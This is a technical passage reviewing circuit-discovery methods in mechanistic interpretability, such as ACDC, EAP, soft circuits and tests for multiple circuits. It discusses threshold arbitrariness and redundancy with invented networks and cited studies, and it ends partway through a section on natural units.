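ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Suppose an edge carries the value e_clean on the clean prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, and L measures the behaviour, for instance as a logit difference. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

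ΔₑL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean.

This estimate is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope of L at the clean value stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. EAP averages the size of the estimate over many prompts, ranks the edges and keeps the top k. The analyst's choice of k therefore determines the smallest effect that gets in, whereas in ACDC the analyst sets the smallest effect and the number of edges follows from it.

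The approximation can be poor. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and actual patching effects (R² = 0.27). An edge just above the cut-off may therefore be included because of estimation error. EAP-IG, a widely used refinement, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

After ranking the edges, the analyst still has to choose which ones to keep. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that taking the top n edges often leaves nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which the analyst must then remove, and offers a greedy search as an alternative. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a third option, in which the analyst sets a performance target instead of τ or k, and a binary search finds the smallest set of top-ranked edges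 that reaches it.

Other methods learn which components to keep. Subnetwork Probing, which the ACDC team adapted for circuits, gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component works normally, at 0 it has its corrupted value, and in between it has a mixture. Training adjusts the mask to minimise, in outline,

(distance from the full model's predictions) + λ × (number of components kept),

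and then each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1. The sparsity penalty λ works like a price, because a component is worth keeping only if it reduces the distance by more than about λ. The model does not determine this price. In one experiment, the ACDC team tried 32 values from 0.01 to 250.

### A gap and a slope

Whether this choice matters depends on how the effects are distributed. Here are two invented networks with ten edges each, ordered by the size of their effect on some behaviour:

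- Network A: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01
- Network B: 0.90, 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37, 0.29, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12

Suppose an edge belongs to the circuit if its effect is greater than τ, and that removing one edge doesn't change the effects of the others.

| τ | Edges in A's circuit | Edges in B's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 5 |
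| 0.20 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 10 |

In network A, every τ from 0.06 to just below 0.60 returns the same four edges, so two analysts could choose thresholds that differ by a factor of nine and still report the same circuit. In network B, each effect is about four fifths of the one before, so lowering τ by a quarter always adds at least one edge until every edge is included. At τ = 0.40 both networks have four-edge circuits, and an analyst couldn't tell from the circuits alone that only A's boundary falls at a gap in the effect sizes. Choosing k instead of τ hides the difference completely, since k = 6 returns six edges from either network.

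A threshold is non-arbitrary when it lies on a plateau, a wide range of values that all return the same edges. The plateau has to be wide compared with the error in the measured effects, or it could be due to chance in the sample. Deciding how wide it must be takes some judgement, but in a case like network A any reasonable standard gives the same answer. A plateau removes only the arbitrariness in the choice of threshold. The effects also depend on the choice of units, behaviour and ablation method, and with different choices the plateau might disappear.

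Even in network B, not everything depends on the threshold. The circuits that different thresholds produce are nested, so no value of τ includes the fifth edge but excludes the first. Some edges are included at every threshold that leaves a circuit worth reporting, and others are borderline. Many ordinary boundaries also have both clear and borderline cases. Everest is clearly a mountain, even though no exact height separates mountains from hills.

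### Do real networks have plateaus?

The clearest plateau comes from transformers compiled from known programs. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the correct circuit of one of them at any τ above zero, because the edges that the program doesn't use have no effect. So a network can have a sharp boundary, but this one was created by the compiler, and nothing comparable in gradient descent sets unused connections to zero.

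For trained models the evidence is less clear. Syed and colleagues plotted EAP's scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI. Edges in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found tended to score further from zero, and only six edges outside that circuit scored beyond ±0.25. So the strongest edges are mostly ones researchers had already identified by other means. But the scores could still decrease gradually across all edges, and the known circuit contains 1,041 edges, far more than the few that stand out.

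Gomes looked for something like a plateau when choosing τ. He or she traced how Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, comes to represent "That was a piece of cake" as similar to "That was easy". Gomes ran an ACDC-style search at many thresholds, replacing words (for example, "cake" with "cupcake"), and plotted the number of edges against τ. At low thresholds the number grew exponentially as τ fell, which is how network B would behave on a larger scale. At higher thresholds it jumped suddenly, which Gomes took to mean that an important component had entered or left the circuit. Gomes's rule was to choose a τ above the exponential range and below any large jump, and to use jumps in the similarity score to settle doubtful cases.

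This rule gave a threshold of 0.007 for "cupcake" and usually one between 0.004 and 0.008. It is better than picking a round number because the position of the jumps depends on the model. But the rule identifies a region, and the analyst picks the point within it. The boundary is non-arbitrary only if the edges stay the same throughout that region, and checking this requires comparing the circuits as well as counting their edges.

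The shape of the list can also change from prompt to prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measure how heavy its tail is by the average rank of an edge, weighted by the edge's share of the total effect:

μ = Σ ℓ · (s_ℓ / S),

where s_ℓ is the size of the ℓ-th largest effect and S is the sum of all of them. Network A has a μ of about 2.6 and network B about 3.8. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Wu and colleagues found heavier tails on prompts where the behaviour was weaker. A fixed number of edges therefore captures less of the total effect on those prompts, and a cut-off that suits one prompt may be too strict for another with the same wording but different words filled in.

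Wu and colleagues also found that adding edges can worsen a circuit's faithfulness score, which is a problem for anyone who sets a target performance. On one prompt testing subject-verb agreement, a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.267 of the full model's score of 1, which is perfect faithfulness. As they added edges, the gap rose to about 80. They attribute such extremes to dividing the score by the full model's own response, which is close to zero on some prompts. Still, a binary search for the smallest adequate circuit assumes that adding edges improves performance, and on single prompts it may not.

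### When the measurements move

Effects, treated so far as fixed numbers, depend on how researchers measure them. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score depended on the ablation method, on which token positions they ablated, on how many reference prompts they averaged over, and on whether they averaged the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Some versions put the score below 0%. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed used the same procedure. An analyst who added edges until a circuit reached 90% faithfulness would stop at a different point under each procedure.

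Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation method and the metric. Three discovery algorithms had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuits of two compiled transformers. When the team redefined the correct circuits using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms, all three recovered them perfectly. The boundary therefore depends on the procedure, but that doesn't make it arbitrary, because these transformers had a correct circuit within each procedure.

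Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much an edge's effect varies under a fixed procedure. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation between prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. In estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

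Variation like this is harmless in network A. Suppose an analyst averages over 100 prompts, which reduces the error to a tenth of the variation between prompts. The fourth edge then has an effect of 0.60, give or take 0.03, which is far above the fifth edge's 0.06. In network B with τ = 0.30, the sixth edge has an effect of 0.29, give or take about 0.015, so it would enter the circuit in about one sample in four. A real model has thousands of edges, and if many of them lie near the cut-off, small errors in the scores produce large differences between circuits.

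Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. The resulting circuits differed greatly, with an average overlap (IoU) of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits for Greater-Than with 28 and 10 edges. The versions differed in how they combined scores across the data and in what values they used for ablation. The circuits' overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

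An unstable circuit does not necessarily have an arbitrary boundary. Méloux and colleagues point out that small samples, poor approximations or a few borderline edges could explain some of the instability. Wu and colleagues have since reduced it with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope along the way, even if most of the change happens where the slope is unusual. For example, if an activation stays still while the slope is 5 and then moves by 1 while the slope is 1, EAP-IG gives it a score of 3, although the output changed by only 1. CEAP multiplies each slope by the movement that took place there, which gives 1. Circuits that CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

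Better estimates and more data can make a circuit reproducible without making its boundary any less arbitrary. With perfect measurements, every analyst who set τ = 0.30 for network B would find the same five edges, and every analyst who set it at 0.20 would find the same seven. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resampled versions exceeds 0.8. This is a sensible test of whether there was enough data, but a circuit could pass it with no plateau anywhere near its threshold. Varying τ as well as the data would be more informative. Makou and colleagues' proposal to keep only the edges that appear in most of several runs has the same limitation, because it removes accidental edges but doesn't change the threshold used in each run.

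### Averaging over circuit sizes

One response is to avoid choosing a size at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, didn't want the threshold to affect which method came out ahead. They therefore test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges, scaled so that 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. The benchmark reports two areas:

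CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards methods for finding components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including behaviour that hurts performance, so lower is better. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers f.

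On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. This is good evidence that the ranking of edges reflects something about the model, even if the cutoff doesn't. When comparing methods, averaging over circuit sizes removes the dependence on a single threshold but introduces a choice of weights. The integral runs over the fraction of edges, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for only about 1% of the area. ACDC's circuit for Greater-Than falls in that range, with 0.2%. Mueller and colleagues also designed the two scores to evaluate methods, not individual circuits, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether a particular head belongs to the IOI circuit.

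### Graded membership

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, drops the boundary instead. A soft circuit assigns every edge a number, the average change in performance when that edge alone is ablated:

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)].

An edge with a large effect belongs to the circuit to a high degree, and one with a tiny effect hardly belongs at all. Network B is then no harder to describe than network A. Graded membership also fits the interventionist accounts well, since almost every edge still counts as relevant and its degree of membership measures how relevant it is.

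Counting mechanisms brings back the need for a cut-off. Sun computed soft circuits for 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma 2-2B, one for each pairing of numbers with one to eight digits, and counted two circuits as equivalent if their edge rankings had a correlation of at least α. This gave one family of circuits at α = 0.4 and roughly five at 0.6, including one for numbers of equal length and one for problems whose first number was longer. The families kept splitting as α rose further, and 80% of them appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun checked the five families with a method that doesn't use α and found similar groups, which is some evidence that they are real. But the number of families still depends on α, and Sun used a cut-off again to draw circuits for comparison, keeping the 200 highest-scoring components.

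The threshold was meant to support the claim that a behaviour depends on certain components *and no others*. Soft circuits remove the arbitrary threshold, but they can't support that claim because they include every component to some degree. That loss is acceptable for a researcher who wants to predict the effect of ablating an edge.

### Testing a circuit against chance

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) propose three strict tests of whether a circuit's boundary is in the right place.

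- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse, within a tolerance ε.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: no edge in the circuit should be unnecessary.

Of six published circuits, the two from compiled transformers passed all three tests. Among the four from trained models, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, one for Python documentation passed only minimality, and the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than passed none. Removing 20% of the edges made little difference for two of the circuits.

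The independence test has the same weakness as the philosophical accounts, because it allows no dependence at all. A large enough sample of prompts will reveal any trace of relevant information in the rest of the network, so almost any circuit in a trained model might fail the test. The equivalence test avoids this by allowing a tolerance, ε, but the analyst has to choose its value.

The minimality test comes closest to using a standard set by the network. To judge whether an edge is necessary, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the edges this added and record how much the performance changes. They repeat this to estimate the effects of edges that presumably don't matter. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if its effect doesn't exceed those of a large enough share of the random edges. A fixed τ doesn't account for how the effects of random edges differ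 between networks. An effect of 0.05 might be large in a network where random edges have effects near 0.001, but negligible in one where they reach 0.1.

The analyst still chooses the share and the significance level, and has to assume that the random paths are irrelevant. In network A these choices would hardly matter if random edges have effects like those of its last six, because the first four edges exceed all of them. Network B has no separate group of negligible edges to compare with, so the result for an edge in the middle of the list would depend on the share required. The test also can't find edges that the analyst wrongly left out of the circuit, only ones that should not be in it.

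## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

A circuit's boundary isn't unique if the same network contains other circuits that work just as well, even if there is a wide plateau in the effect sizes. Researchers usually write as if each behaviour had only one circuit, as in "the IOI circuit". Recent studies have tested this assumption by listing every circuit in very small networks, by searching GPT-2 small for circuits that share as few edges as possible, and by comparing 75 circuits from five Pythia language models.

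### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on every test input.

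To work out what each of these perfect circuits might be computing, they then looked for logic gates (AND, NOR and so on) whose outputs matched each neuron's activations. The average circuit had 536 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to place them in the network.

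As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced these numbers, which fits the idea that spare capacity creates alternatives. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

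These counts overstate the number of competing explanations. Adding a useless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so some of the 85 may be padded versions of others. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, notes that many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for minimality, so padding doesn't explain all of them.

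The counts of interpretations also depend on a lenient test. Another XOR network in the study had 59 perfect circuits, one of which had 24 interpretations. Two of these interpretations differ only at the output neuron, which is NOT u in one and v AND NOT u in the other, where u and v are the neurons that feed the output.

| Inputs | u | v | NOT u | v AND NOT u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
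| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two descriptions disagree only when u and v are both 0, which never happens in normal operation. An experimenter could rule out one of them by setting both neurons to 0 and observing the output. So some of the ambiguity comes from running too few experiments on the network.

### Looking for a second circuit in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for alternatives deliberately. They started from DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to switch on, and trained it to minimise

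fidelity loss + λₛ × sparsity + λ_c × completeness loss + λₒ × overlap.

The fidelity loss is low when the circuit gives the right answers, and the sparsity term penalises every edge the circuit keeps. The completeness loss is low when the rest of the network can't do the task. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which penalises edges that earlier searches have already used. They ran each circuit under zero ablation, so it had to do the task alone. (They call a circuit that can do this a sheaf.)

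On IOI, searching with a penalty on overlap produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46, so the circuits are nearly as different as chance would make them. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

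The circuits look more alike when we compare their components. A and B each contain about 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks. The two sets overlap by 64%, compared with roughly 54% for random selections. The circuits differ mostly in how they connect the components.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But something in GPT-2 leads the searches to some of the same edges. If each search had chosen 3% of the edges at random, there would be practically no chance of even one edge appearing in all 20, and the shared edges alone solve over 90% of the prompts.

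Repeated searches give much more similar results with some methods than with others. The team also tested ACDC, varying only the order in which it visits heads in the same layer, and Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep.

| Search on IOI | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, different random starts | 987 | 20 | 2% |
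| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 1% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| ACDC, values from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all the model's predictions | 499 | 226 | 45% |

The useful comparisons are between rows for the same method. ACDC's circuits have far more in common when ablated edges carry values from a real prompt instead of zeros, and so do Edge Pruning's when they must reproduce the model's probabilities for every token, not just rank the right name higher. In both cases accuracy hardly changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching every prediction preserves edges that have little to do with IOI, which may be true. But many of the alternative circuits also disappear when the circuits have to match GPT-2 more closely, so at least some of them exist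 because the usual test is so lenient.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of the 11 edges that still worked. They found three edges that form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. With this path alone, the model picks the correct name on 86.7% of prompts.

It is surprising that this head now seems to produce the answer. In 2022, Wang and colleagues listed it as one of the two negative name movers, which attend to the answer, "Mary", and lower its logit.

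The wiring suggests how. The path enters the head only through its value input, which determines what the head copies. The queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, receive nothing, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence, in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If it still lowers the score of whatever names it attends to, it will lower John's about twice as much as Mary's, leaving Mary's higher.

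This is an inference from the wiring, and examining the head's attention in the pruned model would test it. If it is right, the three-edge circuit solves IOI by counting names. The intact model does not use that head this way, so the pruning would have created a new procedure from GPT-2's existing parts.

The team also removed these edges from the full model, and the results are hard to explain.

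| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

If these edges mattered only as a path, removing one should do as much damage as removing all three, because a single cut blocks a path. Perhaps each removal reduces the correct name's lead, and the answer changes only when the lead runs out. But once the head's edge to the output is gone, the edge from the MLP block to the head can affect the answer only through the few components that come after the head. It is hard to see why removing that edge too would cause a further drop of 68 percentage points, especially since silencing a head that works against the right answer should, if anything, help.

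Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and no obvious explanation fits. They also say in the main text that they removed edges within the three-edge circuit, but in the table's caption that they removed them from the full model. Only the caption's version is compatible with a starting accuracy of 100%.

The table therefore only weakly supports their claim that no single edge is indispensable. A different experiment suggests that the three edges matter as a group. When the team banned all three, the search found no circuit that solved more than 80% of IOI. It did find good circuits for each of the two name orders separately, where a name's position is enough to determine the answer.

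### Must there always be another circuit?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that alternative circuits should be common. They assume that the contributions of edges add up, so that an edge shifts the logits by about the same amount whichever other edges are present. They also assume that, on every prompt, the full model's logit for its answer exceeds every other logit by at least some margin γ, and that the circuits' logits stay within γ/2 of the full model's.

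1. List edge e's contributions to the logits on all the prompts as a vector **s**ₑ with D entries. The effect of a circuit C is the sum of **s**ₑ over its edges.
2. Round every entry of this sum to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If a circuit has s edges and no contribution is larger than B, there are at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ possible results.
3. A graph with E edges contains (E choose s) circuits of that size. If this number is greater than K, at least two circuits must have the same rounded result.
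4. If the number is large enough, some two circuits with the same result also have few edges in common.
5. Their logits differ by at most δ, and the margin ensures that such small differences don't change the answer.

The counting in steps 2 to 4 shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Two circuits that fail in the same way would also meet the condition. The circuits' agreement with the full model comes from the assumption about γ.

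The counting condition is also hard to meet. In the theorem's simplified graph, each head or MLP block contributes one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁷ circuits. If the logit difference on each prompt could take only ten rounded values, 47 prompts would already allow 10⁴⁷ different sets of results, more than the number of circuits. A graph with 32,491 edges has far more circuits, so many more of them could give the same results by coincidence.

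The assumption that contributions add up is the hardest to accept for IOI, because backup heads start to contribute when other heads fail. The theorem explains how alternative circuits could arise, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 has them.

### Different edges, the same computation

Makou and colleagues varied the data instead of trying to make the circuits differ. Their prompts have the form A B C D … A B C, and the model has to continue with D. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens appear, so they could use rare or common tokens without changing the task. They got the 75 circuits by running ACDC three times on each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control condition, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

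The circuits differed considerably in structure. In the largest model, circuits from the same token-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. Token frequency therefore had a small effect, and most of the variation was present even between runs on the same band.

Their functions differed much less. Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. This improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band the added edges came from. The team also copied the internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. Models with at least 160 million parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

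They found a core as well, but its size depends on how strictly it is defined. The strict core, made up of the edges present in all five conditions, recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. The strict core contained much of the known copying mechanism, in which some heads record the previous token and induction heads use that record to find what comes next. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

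These results would be meaningless if the method could never detect a difference, so the team tested it on a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which an opening cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

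Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits, source-level evaluation, hides the variation. It keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected. For the strict core, switching from edge level to source level raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Source-level scores may therefore come from a much larger circuit than the one a study describes.

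### Why the studies disagree about a core

Chen and colleagues report almost no common core, while Makou and colleagues report one that accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define the core. Suppose each search independently has a 90% chance of including an edge. That edge has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of 20 circuits, but a 99% chance of appearing in at least three of five. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit therefore excludes even edges that each search is very likely to include, and more runs exclude more of them. The core that Makou and colleagues get by keeping only the edges found in every run also performs badly in large models.

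The searches had different aims too. DiscoGP's overlap penalty pushes it away from circuits it has already found, and Méloux and colleagues' enumeration includes every circuit that works, however unusual. Both methods are suited to showing that alternatives exist. ACDC has no such penalty, so Makou and colleagues learned which edges it usually selects. The circuits that a method usually finds for a behaviour can share a common core, while unusual circuits for the same behaviour avoid most of it.

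The common core might still result partly from how ACDC searches. When Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG instead, the circuits had overlaps of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's, although they also had no consistent advantage on their own bands. The tests of what a circuit must do support the same conclusion as the definitions. Makou and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts and compared all of the model's predictions, and in GPT-2 both choices made the circuits from repeated searches more similar.

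### Found or built?

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent check for neural networks, running the same method on networks with random weights, which can't contain the mechanism. The probability that a trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomised copies by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

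Several methods fail this kind of check. The same paper reports that Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations even for random networks, and that Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match an IOI algorithm to untrained language models. But *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that can pass, which looks for readable features in the individual dimensions of a model's activations. In untrained versions of two models, none of its 175 candidates reached the detection threshold, and in a third model 11 did. An unsupervised search of all three untrained models found only one feature, and that feature was not interpretable.

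Chen and colleagues don't report a search on a GPT-2 with random weights. Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of edges from the same trained model, and the circuits always did better. This shows that arbitrary sets of edges don't perform as well as the circuits, but it doesn't show that ACDC would find no circuits in an untrained network.

The check matters most for methods that learn which parts to keep, because selecting parts can itself be a form of training. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) traces this line of work to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights already contains small subnetworks that can match its performance. In the original version of the hypothesis, the subnetworks first need some training of their own. A search that can switch tens of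 thousands of parts on or off might assemble a solution that the full network never uses.

Circuits A and B provide some evidence of this. Chen and colleagues say that both are active when the model runs normally and that each supports the task independently. Yet accuracy falls to 46% when A is removed from the full model, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or B works only when most of the network is switched off. DiscoGP's completeness loss trains the rest of the network towards random guessing, so the search may have chosen A partly because removing it disrupts everything else.

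The three-edge circuit is probably an artifact of the search, and parts of A and B may be too. Makou and colleagues' circuits look more like samples from one redundant mechanism, since they transfer between conditions and contain the same copying heads. None of these studies establishes the stronger claim that a language model has *no* unique mechanism for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues come closest, but their networks are tiny and further interventions would rule out some of their explanations.

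### Kidneys and backup heads

Both kidneys in Craver and colleagues' example work all the time, whereas backup name movers matter mainly when an experimenter disables the ordinary ones. In other models too, later components can compensate for disabled ones, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. This compensation is good evidence that a damaged network has another way to produce the answer, but not that the intact network uses two circuits at once.

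Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction and compare their circuits to kidneys. The effect of removing A counts against this, because the model's performance falls to chance, whereas removing one kidney leaves the other working. Makou and colleagues are more cautious about their own circuits. Their results directly support two explanations, unstable searches and several equally good minimal subgraphs. They consider independent pathways in the model possible, but say that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could give specific evidence for them.

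The philosophers' accounts treat A and B differently from one another, but none selects either circuit as the mechanism.

- **Mutual manipulability (MM)**, with Craver's assumption that experimenters cancel out compensation, counts an edge if changing it affects the answer once its substitutes are out of action, and if doing the task changes what the edge carries. This could admit edges from both circuits and many from neither. Backup heads could qualify too.
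- **Matched interlevel experiments (MIE)** leave redundant edges undecided, as they do a single kidney. Success in isolation doesn't settle the matter either, since a part's activity has to match what it normally does. Head 7 in layer 10 normally lowers Mary's logit relative to John's, and in the three-edge circuit it must do the opposite.
- **No De-Coupling (NDC)** accepts each kidney as an adequate set of parts by itself. Nothing can disturb the regulation of the blood without also affecting that kidney, which would otherwise compensate. Circuit A has no such protection. An experimenter can overwrite an edge into the output that A leaves out, and make the model prefer "John" without changing anything in A. The same is true of B.

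By NDC's standard, any circuit that omits an edge into the output fails in the same way, so an adequate set would, awkwardly, have to include all of those edges, even ones that normally carry almost nothing relevant to IOI. Minimality might then exclude everything earlier in the network. Applied to the worm, the same reasoning might leave only the muscles.

### Reporting a class of circuits

When several circuits pass the same test and the evidence doesn't single one out, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set, which it calls an equivalence class. In practice nobody can list every member for a language model, but researchers can estimate how often each edge appears by repeating the search. An edge that appears in nearly every circuit is a stronger candidate for being part of the mechanism than one that appears once, although the frequencies depend on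 the search method.

The class also depends on which interventions researchers test. Adding interventions that a circuit must predict correctly can eliminate candidates, while dropping interventions never does. In the XOR example, setting two neurons to 0 would separate two descriptions that had seemed equally good. But testing more interventions won't always leave one circuit. If two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

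Researchers also need a way to tell whether two circuits in the class do the same thing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a method that doesn't require knowing what either circuit computes. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they generate variants of each model and check whether variants of the same model have more similar internal representations than variants of different models. On IOI, their agreement score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

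The method could help establish whether circuits that share few edges are versions of one mechanism. However, Sun and Toneva's comparison needs a boundary to start from, because they generate the variants by altering components that earlier studies had left outside the IOI circuit and assume that this doesn't change the interpretation.

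## Does a network have natural units from which circuits are built?

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. Engineers chose these divisions when they designed the transformer, and nothing in training requires a head to do exactly one job. A circuit's boundary can only run between units, so a circuit made of heads can't separate the two signals that IOI's S-inhibition heads send. With units that cut across heads, an analyst could draw a boundary that matches no set of heads.

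This source of arbitrariness would disappear if a network's own structure favoured one division into parts over the alternatives. Those parts would be the network's natural units.

### Near-decomposability

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed a criterion for such parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Simon's example was a building whose rooms are fairly well insulated from each other and divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours the cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature, but differences between rooms last for days. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently, and over long periods it affects the others only through its average temperature.

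Here is an invented system of four units. Each entry gives the strength of the interaction between two of them.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.9 | – | 0 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0.8 |
| d | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |

The average interaction is 0.85 within parts and 0.05 between them if the parts are {a, b} and {c, d}. If the parts are instead {a, c} and {b, d}, the averages are 0.1 within and 0.425 between. Anyone who applies Simon's criterion to these four units will therefore choose the first division.

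But the criterion doesn't choose the units. Suppose a second analyst describes the system using sums and differences of the original units:

p = (a + c)/√2, q = (a − c)/√2, r = (b + d)/√2, s = (b − d)/√2.

If the interactions are linear, the matrix becomes:

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| q | 0 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| r | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.1 |

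The diagonal entries are each new unit's effect on itself. The obvious parts are now {p, r} and {q, s}, with an average interaction of 0.85 within a part and 0.025 between parts. This division is even cleaner than the first, yet each part involves all four original units.

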